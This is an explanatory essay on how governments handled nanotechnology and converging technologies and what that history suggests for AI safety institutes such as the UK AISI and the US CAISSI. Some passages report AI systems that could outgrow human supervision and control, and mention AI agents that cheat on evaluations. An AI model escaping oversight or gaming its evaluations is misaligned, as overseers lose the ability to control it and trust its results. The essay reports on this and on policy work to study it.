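# How governments absorbed nanotechnology and converging technologies, and lessons for AI safety institutes

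## Nanotechnology, converging technologies and today's AI safety institutes

Nanotechnology is research and engineering with matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, a nanometre being one billionth of a metre. It includes catalysts, coatings, computer chips and particles that carry drugs. The word first became widely known with a more ambitious meaning, in which machines the size of large molecules would build almost any product atom by atom. Around 2000 the US government put large sums into work under that name, and dozens of other governments followed. Within two years American officials had outlined a second agenda, "converging technologies", which treated nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science as one project. Governments funded part of each agenda and dropped much of the rest. They also set up coordinating offices, commissioned studies of the future,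 funded research on hazards and wrote reporting rules for companies, and some of these efforts continue today.

Since November 2023 governments have been setting up similar bodies for advanced artificial intelligence, called AI safety institutes. The institutes test the most capable current AI models, known as frontier models, and study the risks these pose. Their officials face a situation much like the one nanotechnology officials faced. The technology is young, companies hold most of the data, and some leading experts warn of a catastrophe that nobody can safely test for. The nanotechnology case is useful to anyone designing or judging an AI safety institute because twenty-five years is long enough to show what became of the promises, the fears and the offices.

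### From Feynman's talk to grey goo

In December 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave an after-dinner talk at the California Institute of Technology called "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". He asked how small people could write and build, and estimated that the whole Encyclopaedia Britannica would fit on the head of a pin. He imagined using tools to make smaller tools, and those to make still smaller ones, and argued that placing atoms one at a time would violate no law of physics. He offered two prizes of $1,000, one of them for an electric motor that would fit inside a cube 1/64 of an inch on a side. William McLellan, an engineer, won that prize within a year by building the motor by hand with existing tools, so his work met the terms without showing how to build anything smaller.

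According to the Foresight Institute's *A brief history of nanotechnology*, Feynman's ideas drew little attention until Eric Drexler, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), popularised them under the name "nanotechnology". Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute, so it has a stake in this account. But the historian W. Patrick McCray has noted that the founders of the later US programme also liked to trace their field back to Feynman's talk.

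Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* centers on the assembler, a proposed molecular machine that would position molecules to build other structures. His precedent was biology, where programmable molecular construction already happens. Ribosomes in every living cell read a strand of genetic instructions and join amino acids in the order it specifies. Drexler expected engineers to design new proteins first, build simple machines from them, and then use those machines to build tougher ones. A mature assembler would bring a reactive molecule to a chosen spot on a workpiece, where it would bond, and then fetch the next. Given the right instructions, it could also build a second assembler. This ability to replicate mattered because a single machine adding a few atoms at a time would take far too long to make anything a person could hold, while a vast population of them would not.

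Production by such means is called molecular manufacturing, or molecular nanotechnology. The proposal has changed since 1986. In a letter added to the 2007 edition of the book, Drexler wrote that self-copying assemblers are needlessly complex and inefficient, and he favoured manufacturing systems that would fit on a desktop. The Foresight Institute describes how the later design, the nanofactory, would work. Fixed molecular machinery would place reactive fragments on a workpiece with atomic precision to make building blocks some nanometres across, and robotic machinery would then join the blocks into larger and larger units until the product reached ordinary size. Nobody has built an assembler or a nanofactory. Richard Smalley, a chemist and Nobel laureate, held that assemblers are physically impossible, and he and Drexler debated this in print in 2003.

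Self-copying also gave rise to the fear of grey goo, an imagined catastrophe in which self-copying machines consume living matter out of control. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler calculated how quickly replicators, his term for machines that copy themselves, could multiply. If each replicator took 1,000 seconds to build a copy, the population would double 36 times in ten hours, turning one machine into about 68.7 billion. At that rate the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if their raw material lasted, but in any real vessel it would run out first.

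The sum is correct, but it is little evidence that the catastrophe could happen, because any quantity that keeps doubling outgrows the Earth, bacteria included. Somebody would first have to build assemblers with everything they need to copy themselves. The machines would also have to use plants, soil and air as raw material instead of a prepared chemical supply, and spread faster than people could destroy them. Each condition raises a separate question about chemistry or engineering, and a government that wanted to know whether to worry would have had to ask chemists and engineers. The phrase spread much faster than these questions did, and by the early 2000s officials had to respond to public alarm.

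### The programmes and the institutes

The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) coordinates nanoscale research across the US federal government. President Bill Clinton announced it at Caltech in January 2000, and a statute of December 2003 gave the federal nanotechnology programme a legal basis. The NNI has no laboratories and makes no grants. Each member agency, such as the National Science Foundation or the Department of Energy, asks Congress for money and spends it on its own projects. A subcommittee of agency officials, under the White House's National Science and Technology Council, agrees on common goals, and a small coordination office provides staff support. The NNI can influence agencies' plans but has no influence over firms. Regulating nanomaterials falls to agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency, under laws that mostly predate nanotechnology.

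Converging technologies, or NBIC after the initials of the four fields, never acquired even that much structure. The National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department held a workshop in December 2001, and two of the foundation's staff, the engineer Mihail Roco and the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge, edited the resulting report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. They argued that the four fields meet at the nanoscale, where all of them work with the same building blocks, and that a joint effort could improve people's senses, memory, health and ability to work together. In 2004 a European Commission expert group responded with its own agenda, which started from social goals and put much less weight on enhancing individuals. Nobody ran convergence the way officials ran the NNI. It had no permanent office, little or no dedicated budget and no legal powers, and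 consisted of reports, workshops and scattered research projects.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its current name. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Rough (2026) notes that the UK government takes "safety" to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI, accidental or deliberate, and that researchers still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. The oldest such body is the UK's, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its two directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In July 2026 ministers broke up the science and technology department, to which AISI had belonged, and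 assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government, as set out in *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

AISI is best known for examining new models before release, which it does by invitation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way, but note that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. This weakness became plain in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Two months later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the country's protection against AI risks, including the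 lack of statutory powers for model access and of a power to stop. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries, including France and Japan, that have set up bodies on the same pattern.

The US counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency of the Commerce Department, and has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* focused on the removal of the word "safety". On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By mid-October, the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards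 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The US centre's powers are as limited as AISI's. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, and help with voluntary standards. Unlike AISI, the centre must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

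It is harder to say who runs CAISSI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre had no permanent director in November 2026, and the head of NIST was filling in. Its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of AISI's. Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A Commerce official cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) dated the White House's role to about April, when Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee advanced a bill in June to write the centre into law. By comparison, the NNI's statute was signed about four years after the initiative was announced.

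### Four senses of "absorbed"

Whether governments absorbed nanotechnology depends on what "absorbed" means. The word can refer to four outcomes, any of which can occur without the others.

1. Officials adopt the word. The evidence is a term in the title of a programme, a budget or a statute, and the term may have changed its meaning on the way there.
2. Money flows. The evidence is spending under the new heading, ideally after subtracting older projects that only changed their label.
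3. Somebody pursues the original technical goal. The evidence is a funded attempt at what the first proponents proposed, with milestones that it could miss.
4. Somebody examines the original risk claim. The evidence is that competent people asked whether the feared event could happen and published their reasoning. A finding of "no" counts in full. Research on some other hazard that happens to share the name does not count.

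Nanotechnology easily passes the first two. McCray estimated that US spending would come close to $25 billion by the end of Barack Obama's presidency. It does badly on the third, because nearly all of the money went to materials science, devices and medicine, as both the Foresight Institute and its critics agree. One exception was an office of the US Department of Energy, which took up atomically precise manufacturing, a close relative of Drexler's goal, around 2016. The fourth is the easiest to misjudge, because governments paid for a good deal of safety research, but most of it examined whether tiny particles harm lungs, cells and rivers. Those hazards are real and needed study, but research on them doesn't answer the question about assemblers. Convergence scores lower still, since the term circulated for some years but attracted little money.

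The four outcomes apply differently to AI. Private companies are pursuing the original goal, machines with general intelligence, with their own money and at enormous scale, so the third outcome came about without any government choosing it. The fourth is therefore the real test of a safety institute. The field's founding fear is that AI systems will improve themselves and escape human control. On 30 November 2026 AISI publicly took a position on this fear. Burnham read the conclusion of *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) to a parliamentary committee. According to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026), de Zoete and Burnikell believe that AI may outgrow people's ability to supervise and restrain it if development continues as it is, though they are "highly uncertain"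 about this. They also wrote that no reliable evidence shows today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

A letter is a limited form of examination, and its value depends on the testing behind it. Still, this one addresses the founding claim directly, and its signatories state how sure they are. CAISI has a different remit, as NIST directs it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The wording allows for other work, and the centre's researchers have written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which comes close to the question of control. But an institute could assess all the listed risks well without examining whether people will be able to control the systems it tests, just as toxicologists could study nanoparticles well without examining whether grey goo was possible.

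### People and organisations in both worlds

Some of the same people and organisations appear in the histories of both nanotechnology and AI safety, and the Foresight Institute is the clearest case. Drexler, Christine Peterson and James Bennett founded it in 1986 to promote nanotechnology and prepare for it. Many of its first members came from the L5 Society, a club for people who hoped to settle space. From 2005 to 2009 the institute's name included "Nanotech". It still awards the yearly Feynman Prizes for nanotechnology, but it now lists artificial intelligence "for science and safety" first among its fields, ahead of nanotechnology. It also runs a programme on "existential hope", a term that Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord introduced in a 2015 paper for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for research on threats to humanity's survival.

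Drexler followed a similar path. *Engines of Creation* already dealt with artificial intelligence, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote its foreword. In 2019 Drexler published *Reframing Superintelligence* with the same Oxford centre, arguing that very capable AI could develop as a wide range of services, each built for a bounded task, rather than as a single agent with its own goals. The argument resembles his views on assemblers. In both fields he came to prefer specialised machinery under human direction to one self-sufficient machine, and he thought the change removed much of the danger.

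In government, the links are between offices. NIST, which houses CAISI, was one of the six agencies in the NNI's first budget. NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, co-sponsored the convergence workshop. The NNI took its direction from the White House science office, and Lutnick asked that office's director, Michael Kratsios, to help manage CAISI. These links are weak evidence that institutional memory has survived, though, especially after twenty-five years.

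The AI institutes are not descendants of the Foresight Institute. AISI advertises for people from AI companies and universities, and its claim to credibility rests on tests of actual models. But the futurists' standing has changed. In the 2000s the Stanford biophysicist Steven Block wanted nanoscience to keep away from Drexler's circle because of what he called the "giggle factor", and the people who ran the official programme mostly kept away. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records that in November 2026 a British prime minister warned of AI that builds itself without human control and asked his safety institute to publish its letter on the risks the same afternoon.

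### Timeline, 1986 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation* and co-founds the Foresight Institute |
| January 2000 | President Clinton announces the National Nanotechnology Initiative |
| December 2001 | US officials hold the workshop that launches the converging-technologies agenda |
| December 2003 | Drexler and Smalley dispute assemblers in print; President George W. Bush signs the nanotechnology statute |
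| 2004 | A European Commission expert group answers the US convergence report |
| 2007 | Drexler drops self-copying assemblers in favour of desktop-scale manufacturing systems |
| 2019 | Drexler publishes *Reframing Superintelligence*, on advanced AI |
| November 2023 | The UK founds its AI Safety Institute, and the US announces one |
| February 2025 | The UK body becomes the AI Security Institute |
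| June 2025 | The US body becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| July 2026 | UK ministers assign AISI to the Cabinet Office |
| September 2026 | The White House asks AI companies to withhold new models from AISI, which regains access after 17 days |
| Autumn 2026 | The US centre takes its third name, CAISSI |
| 30 November 2026 | AISI publishes its warning that AI could outrun human control |

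## Deciding what the programme covers and what it is called

By 2001, Drexler's word "nanotechnology" was the name of a US federal budget category that covered new materials, sensors, computer memory and cancer tests but had no line for assemblers. Officials changed what the word covered in a little over four years, mostly in committee.

### From staff meetings to the president's budget

In November 1996 staff from several federal agencies began meeting regularly to compare their plans for nanoscale research. According to the National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002), an early outside review of the NNI, the group stayed informal until September 1998, when it became an official working group of the National Science and Technology Council. It then built a case with a published survey of nanoscale laboratories around the world and a January 1999 workshop, led by the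 chemist Paul Alivisatos and Stan Williams of Hewlett-Packard, that produced a detailed research agenda.

Roco, who chaired the group, took its case to the White House in March 1999. By his later account, he had ten minutes, competed with about a dozen other topics, and asked for half a billion dollars for the 2001 fiscal year. The agencies were already spending $255 million a year on research they classed as nanoscale, so his request would roughly double their spending.

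He had two allies there, Clinton's science adviser Neal Lane and the economic adviser Thomas Kalil. *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (Lane and Kalil, 2005) describes their approach. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's budget, gives each agency a figure to plan around. Lane and Kalil told the science agencies that they would fight for any nanoscale funding requested above that figure. This gave any agency with a laboratory a reason to look for nanoscale work in its portfolio. Lane and Kalil also collected "grand challenges" that a politician could explain in a sentence, such as storing the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube.

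Clinton adopted the National Nanotechnology Initiative late in 1999 and announced it at Caltech on 21 January 2000. He quoted Feynman's question about arranging atoms one by one, spoke of fitting the contents of the Library of Congress into a device the size of a sugar cube, and warned that some of the goals would take twenty years or more. His budget proposed raising nanoscale spending by 83 per cent, from $270 million to $495 million, of which Congress granted $422 million. The proposed increase was part of a larger plan to correct what the White House saw as an imbalance between biomedical research, which had been growing fast, and the physical sciences, which had not.

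The National Research Council gives a higher figure for the same year, $464 million, in its table of early budgets:

| Agency ($ million) | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 (estimate) | 2003 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 97 | 150 | 199 | 221 |
| Department of Defense | 70 | 123 | 180 | 201 |
| Department of Energy | 58 | 88 | 91 | 139 |
| National Institutes of Health | 32 | 40 | 41 | 43 |
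| NASA | 5 | 22 | 46 | 51 |
| NIST | 8 | 33 | 38 | 44 |
| Other agencies | 0 | 8 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| Total | 270 | 464 | 604.9 | 709.9 |

Agencies that joined after the first budget account for only $8 million of the 2001 total, so most of the gap between $422 million and $464 million probably comes from the founding agencies counting more of their work. The council described President Bush's request of $485 million for 2002 as almost 15 per cent above the previous year, which is correct if the 2001 figure is $422 million, but the rise is under 5 per cent if it is $464 million.

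Some of the later growth also came from relabelling. Members of the NNI's coordinating subcommittee told the council that 25 to 30 per cent of the $140 million rise in 2002 came from existing research that agencies had reclassified or reallocated. For 2003, they said, only the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health had any new money in their increases. Those two increases made up $24 million of the $105 million total rise, so by this account more than three-quarters of the 2003 growth was money the agencies already had. Some of that money may still have changed what scientists did, if agencies moved it to different projects rather than just relabelling existing ones, but the council's figures don't separate the two.

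The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which Bush signed in December 2003, authorised about $3.68 billion over four years, rising from $809.8 million for 2005 to $1.02 billion for 2008. The National Science Foundation's share was $1.73 billion, the Energy Department's $1.46 billion, NIST's $307 million, NASA's $154 million and the Environmental Protection Agency's $25 million. The Act set no sums for the Pentagon or the National Institutes of Health, two of the largest spenders. It only authorised the spending, and Congress still had to vote the money each year. Lane and Kalil, who supported the law, wrote two years later that its main practical effect so far had been more reviews and reporting.

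### What the definition let in

These totals depend on what counts as nanotechnology. OMB put a definition in its budget instructions so that agencies would report on the same basis. The NNI's public version of the definition had three conditions, and a project had to meet all of them.

1. Size: the work deals with matter at the atomic, molecular or macromolecular level, at about 1 to 100 nanometres.
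2. Novelty: it creates or uses structures, devices or systems that have new properties or functions because they are small.
3. Control: it involves the ability to control or manipulate matter at the atomic scale.

OMB's wording also covered basic research on how matter behaves at this scale, computer modelling, and fitting nanoscale parts into larger products. Applied strictly, the three conditions sort research roughly as follows.

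| Research | Size | Novelty | Control | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots, crystals whose colour depends on their diameter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Micromachines, such as the motion sensors in airbags | No, a thousand times too large | No | No | No |
| A new drug molecule made by ordinary synthesis | Borderline | Rarely, since its effects come from its structure | Yes | Doubtful |
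| Carbon black, the fine soot that strengthens tyres | Yes | Yes | Weak | Doubtful |
| A smaller transistor that works as before | Yes, below 100 nanometres | No | Yes | No |
| An assembler, or a computer model of one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Without the novelty condition, the definition would have covered most of chemistry, because chemists have always worked with objects about a nanometre across. Lane and Kalil say the NNI was never meant to pay for all research at the nanometre scale, and that it stressed properties that appear only there. But deciding whether a property is new, and whether it is due to size, takes judgement, and the agencies that reported the totals judged their own projects.

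The last row of the table, molecular manufacturing, matters most for the dispute that followed. It meets every condition. The parts of an assembler would be a few nanometres across, it would do something no larger machine can do, and its whole purpose is to control matter at the atomic scale. A simulation would count too, and researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center simulated gears made from carbon nanotubes in the late 1990s. The definition in the 2003 Act fits molecular manufacturing even better, since it has no size limits and includes manufacturing at the atomic and molecular levels.

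So the spending plan, not the definition, kept molecular manufacturing out of the programme. In 2001 the agencies put $144 million into fundamental research, $149 million into the grand challenges, $78 million into research centres, $76 million into instruments and facilities, and $17 million into social questions and training. Each agency controlled its own share. Anyone who wanted to work towards an assembler, a machine that builds things, therefore had to persuade a programme manager that it served the agency's mission, and then reviewers from established fields that it was good science. None of the grand challenges was to build an assembler. The closest entries in the plan, as the National Research Council reproduces it, are a planned collaboration on "nanorobotics" and some measurement work, due after 2006, that might provide a blueprint for nanomachines.

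The same plan shows how the programme kept broad support. Of the eleven agencies listed, ten had signed up to work on nanostructured materials and ten on the "lab-on-a-chip", a miniature device for chemical tests, but only three on nanorobotics. A materials scientist, a weapons laboratory and a cancer researcher could all see their own work in the first two topics. A programme defined by Drexler's goal would have had far fewer supporters. Universities also benefited, receiving about two-thirds of the money. Lane and Kalil report that by 2005 eleven agencies had nanotechnology budgets, another eleven were attending the meetings, and annual spending had passed $1 billion.

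### The dispute over Feynman and the funding

In his 2004 article *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding*, Drexler described these events as a kind of takeover. He argued that the idea of building atom by atom had made the word "nanotechnology" famous and started the international race for funding. Specialists in many fields then stretched the word to cover anything with nanoscale features, which let unrelated research share in the excitement. In his account, the leaders of this coalition later feared that public worry about dangerous nanomachines would threaten their budgets, so they tried to exclude the original idea from the field and declared it impossible.

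There is good evidence for the first part of this claim. Clinton sold the programme with Feynman's question about arranging atoms, and the official definition had room for molecular manufacturing, so leaving it out was a choice, even if only by default. Including it would also have been cheap. One per cent of the 2001 budget was $4.6 million, enough to pay several groups to work out detailed designs and look for any step that would fail. In 2003 Congress added only a single feasibility study. The programme's advocates had promised that it would pay for research too risky and too distant for companies, so its failure to spend one per cent on the most distant idea in its field is hard to excuse.

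The charge about motive is weaker. Officials may well have worried about frightening the public, but many chemists and physicists sincerely thought the proposal was wrong, and a reviewer who thinks so will reject it for that reason alone.

The coalition also did not take money that had been meant for assemblers. Agencies were already spending a quarter of a billion dollars a year on nanoscale research before the initiative began. In Lane and Kalil's history, the field grew out of laboratory results: the scanning tunnelling microscope, which let IBM researchers spell out their company's name with 35 xenon atoms, and new structures such as carbon nanotubes and quantum dots. These gave scientists things they could measure and make in 2000. The builders' best argument is that a public agency should pay for experiments that somebody knows how to do. Nobody knew how to build an assembler, and if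 one is possible, building it would probably require better microscopes, better models and better control of molecules, all of which the NNI funded. A narrower programme might have spent its money on designs that no one could test, then lost support when nothing came of them.

Lane and Kalil also point to results, including a rise in articles on nanoscale science from 1 per cent of papers in widely cited journals in 1992 to over 5 per cent by 2003. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the period begins eight years before the NNI and because researchers, like agencies, had learned to use the word. Their examples are more persuasive because they don't depend on what anyone calls the field. They include gold-coated particles that heat up and kill cancer cells, and a scale sensitive enough to weigh a single protein.

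The disagreement is about whether, in 2000, there was a next step towards molecular manufacturing that a competent reviewer could have judged and an agency could have paid for. Drexler thought there was, in protein engineering and in detailed design work. The builders could answer that agencies already supported protein engineering for other reasons, which is true, but nobody was asking those grantees to build machines. Lane and Kalil, although on the builders' side, reported in 2005 a common complaint that tight budgets had made peer review so conservative that scientists joked about having to do an experiment before they could apply for the grant. They wanted a special award for high-risk nanoscale work to get around this. Reviewers that conservative would have turned down a radical proposal whether or not it was any good, so the lack of a budget line is weak evidence about whether molecular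 manufacturing was feasible.

On the whole, Drexler was right that the programme adopted the word "nanotechnology" but dropped the original goal, but the builders were also right that the broad definition allowed it to fund a great deal of sound science. Neither side could show in 2004 what a small, serious attempt at the original goal would have found, because nobody had funded one. Once "nanotechnology" meant materials science, Drexler and his supporters also had to rename their idea, which they had called nanotechnology, to "molecular nanotechnology" or "molecular manufacturing" and explain the difference every time.

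### New names for AI bodies

Unlike the NNI, which still has its original name, some AI safety institutes have changed theirs. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to help develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, or commit fraud and child abuse, and would not deal with freedom of speech. It also set up a team with the Home Office to work on criminal misuse.

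Britain kept studying whether AI could escape human control, the fear behind AISI's founding, though the institute's new name might suggest it had stopped. In July 2025, five months after the name change, AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control and acting as their designers intend. The institute's letter to the prime minister in November 2026 was about the same problem. The new name did mark a narrowing, because the public debate about "safety" had included bias and speech.

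The US change of June 2025 went further. Lutnick presented it as a break with regulation and censorship carried out in the name of security. The new remit added assessments of foreign AI systems, and the centre later compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. Much of the old work continued, however. MeriTalk quotes Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to write the centre into law, as telling a hearing that it has had "many of the same functions" under both administrations. Kratsios, the White House science director, also supported the centre at that hearing, but he said it should focus on standards, which he regards as NIST's real strength, whereas Obernolte had stressed its testing of models.

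The third American name, CAISSI, came with Trump's Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents. The order's reasoning, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), is that today's leading systems do more than imitate parts of human intelligence and increasingly represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence".

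The order defines Super Intelligence far more modestly, as the "technologies and systems" that federal law already covers as artificial intelligence. That law, section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Spam filters and film recommendation software fit this description. In ordinary use, superintelligence means a mind that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, and most people in the industry still treat it as something to come. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. The term is plainly wrong for a spam filter, though its accuracy for the most advanced systems is debatable.

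The order has had little legal effect so far. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (Wiley Rein, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording until someone amends them. But according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order also gave the president's science assistant, Kratsios, 60 days, until the end of November 2026, to propose a federal definition of Super Intelligence for Congress to enact. Wiley Rein expects any such proposal to affect the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards and research by the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department. A new definition in those laws could change what the agencies are allowed to fund.

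Agencies have adopted the term at different speeds. NIST changed its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after Trump signed the order, but the page still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its new heading. NASA retitled an explainer, so Friesen (2024) is now called *What is Super Intelligence?*, a term the government adopted two years after it was written. Giella found that the State Department described a supply-chain agreement as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then used "AI" four times further down the page. Outside the executive branch, some politicians have openly resisted the term. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or close to real superintelligence.

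Lieu's objection has some force, because "superintelligence" already had another meaning. In the same week as his remark, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, by which he meant systems beyond human control, but a bill that banned "Super Intelligence" as the order defines it would ban spam filters. Much the same thing happened to Drexler's use of "nanotechnology". In both cases officials applied the name of a distant and possibly dangerous goal to a whole field of ordinary work. People who wanted to discuss pursuing or preventing the goal itself then had to explain first that they did not mean the ordinary work.

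### Checking the name against the remit and the money

Anyone assessing a programme of this kind can compare its name, the remit in its founding documents, and its spending lines. Officials usually write these at different times and for different readers, so some mismatch is normal. An assessor can ask what the name would lead an outsider to expect, and whether the remit's written definition covers the goal and the fear that made the subject famous. The spending lines need the most care because existing projects may have been relabelled. In 2003, the NNI's budget grew by $100 million, but only $24 million of the increase was new money. The only way to detect this is to ask what the same projects were called the year before.

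If a programme's name is much grander than its remit and spending, somebody is probably using the name for its prestige. The "Super Intelligence" order is an extreme case, since the new name came with the old definition and no new work. The harm is mostly confusion, but it can be worse if voters or legislators believe that an agency is handling a problem because the agency is named after it.

A gap between remit and spending is more informative. If the documents permit a line of work but the budget doesn't fund it, either somebody decided against it or nobody took it up. An assessor should ask who was responsible and whether they recorded a reason. In 2001, the plan gave no reason for leaving molecular manufacturing unfunded. The same check applies to CAISSI, whose remit permits but does not require research on human control of advanced AI. An assessor should look for a team, a budget and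 published results on that question.

A body can also do more than its name suggests, as AISI does with its research on control. This reflects well on the current staff, but a minister looking for savings could later call such work outside the purpose of a "security" institute. A written remit that names the work would protect it better than having the word "safety" in the title.

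## Turning a foresight report into policy

Foresight is the organised study of possible futures to inform present decisions. Governments often commission it hoping it will help settle a programme's remit and budget. The American and European reports on converging technologies show how hard that is. Both had official sponsors and are old enough to judge by their results.

### The American report and its predictions

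The convergence workshop took place on 3 and 4 December 2001 at the request of the White House subcommittee that coordinates nanotechnology, which Roco chaired. He and Bainbridge edited the report, which came out in June 2002. About eighty people from agencies, companies and universities contributed to its 396 pages. But Nordmann points out in *European Experiments* that most of the later discussion was about just 26 of those pages, the executive summary and overview, which seem to represent the views of all the contributors.

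Nordmann doubts that everyone agreed to them. The contributors included careful scholars such as the sociologist Sherry Turkle, and he finds it hard to reconcile their presence with the overview's confident tone. He wrote the rival European report, so he is not neutral, but the tone is easy to see in the text. The overview lists twenty ways in which convergence "could" benefit humanity within 10 to 20 years, then describes each as something that "will" happen. Counting from the workshop, the deadline fell between the end of 2011 and the end of 2021. Here are four of the twenty.

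| Prediction for 2011 to 2021 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fast links between brains and machines will transform factory work, control cars and ensure military superiority | Wrong. Implants let a small number of paralysed people control computers and robotic arms, but factories and drivers do without them |
| Control over the genetics of people, animals and crops will greatly benefit human welfare, and a broad consensus on the ethics will form along the way | Half right. British regulators approved the first CRISPR gene-editing treatment in November 2023, but there is still no consensus on editing embryos or on modified crops |
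| Comfortable wearable sensors and computers will make everyone more aware of their health and surroundings | Mostly right about health, for people who can afford a smartwatch, but few people wear a pollution sensor |
| Robots and software agents will be far more useful, because they will work on principles compatible with human goals | Right about the usefulness of software agents, though a few years late. Their compatibility with human goals is still in question, and AI safety institutes study it |

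The successes came largely from consumer electronics and machine learning, which grew without any convergence programme. The clearest failure depended on understanding the brain. By December 2004, Coenen, Rader and Fleischer had already noted in *Of Visions, Dreams and Nightmares* that most of the report's visions relied on cognitive science, yet that field's limits got the least attention.

Nobody could score some of the other claims as right or wrong. Contributors wrote of world peace and "a higher level of compassion", and of a predictive science of society that would let authorities prevent harmful behaviour. One proposed a sixth sense for taking in a whole book at once. An official can't do much with such ideas, except perhaps ask what the first experiment would be. The editors deserve credit for attaching a deadline to their main list, which many forecasters avoid doing.

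### Why the European group chose social goals

Mike Rogers, a programme officer in the European Commission's foresight unit, was among the report's first readers. He urged the Commission to take up the subject, with more attention to the social sciences and European values. In an internal review, he and a colleague complained that the Americans had nothing to say about poverty or about the 95 per cent of humanity who live outside the United States. The Commission set up a 25-member expert group in December 2003. Kristine Bruland, a historian at the University of Oslo, chaired the group, and Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, served as rapporteur and drafted the text. The group met four times and delivered its report in July 2004.

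*Converging Technologies* (Nordmann, 2004) defined converging technologies as technologies and bodies of knowledge "that enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal". Under this definition, somebody has to choose the goal, because the technologies don't determine it. The Americans had chosen human performance. A Canadian foresight team had chosen health, food and ecosystems, and a Norwegian researcher suggested waters where salmon thrive. The report proposed that Europeans set several goals through a public process, and called this approach Converging Technologies for the European Knowledge Society. Its sample projects were language processing, the treatment of obesity, and buildings that generate energy and recycle waste.

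The group had several reasons for not making enhancing individuals the goal. The scientific reason was that emotions, meaning and much of thinking may depend on people's social lives as well as on the brain's physical structure, so engineers who work only on the brain could miss what they are trying to improve. The moral reasons were that it is unclear how freely people choose to get an implant when their competitors for a job have one, and that people who come to see themselves as perfectible machines may stop believing in moral choice. The group also worried about military uses, and asked for a strict line between Europe's research and military ambitions.

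The report illustrates a more practical doubt with a short science fiction story. Companies start selling brain implants that give the user instant access to expert knowledge. For some buyers the implants never work, and a few go mad. The product fails because a voice-operated wristband that does the same job has already been on sale for several years. Nordmann's group meant the story as a warning about assumptions, not as a forecast, but it has proved more accurate than the American prediction about brains and machines.

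The group preferred "engineering for the mind" to "engineering of the mind". A tool that helps people find information or make decisions together would be an example of the first, and an implant of the second. The distinction is useful for choosing projects, but it is less sharp than it looks. The group conceded in its report that new tools can also change how people think, as video games do, so the mind is a design target either way. The moral argument about machines is weaker still, because thousands of people already had cochlear implants in 2004 and nothing suggests that they had stopped making moral choices.

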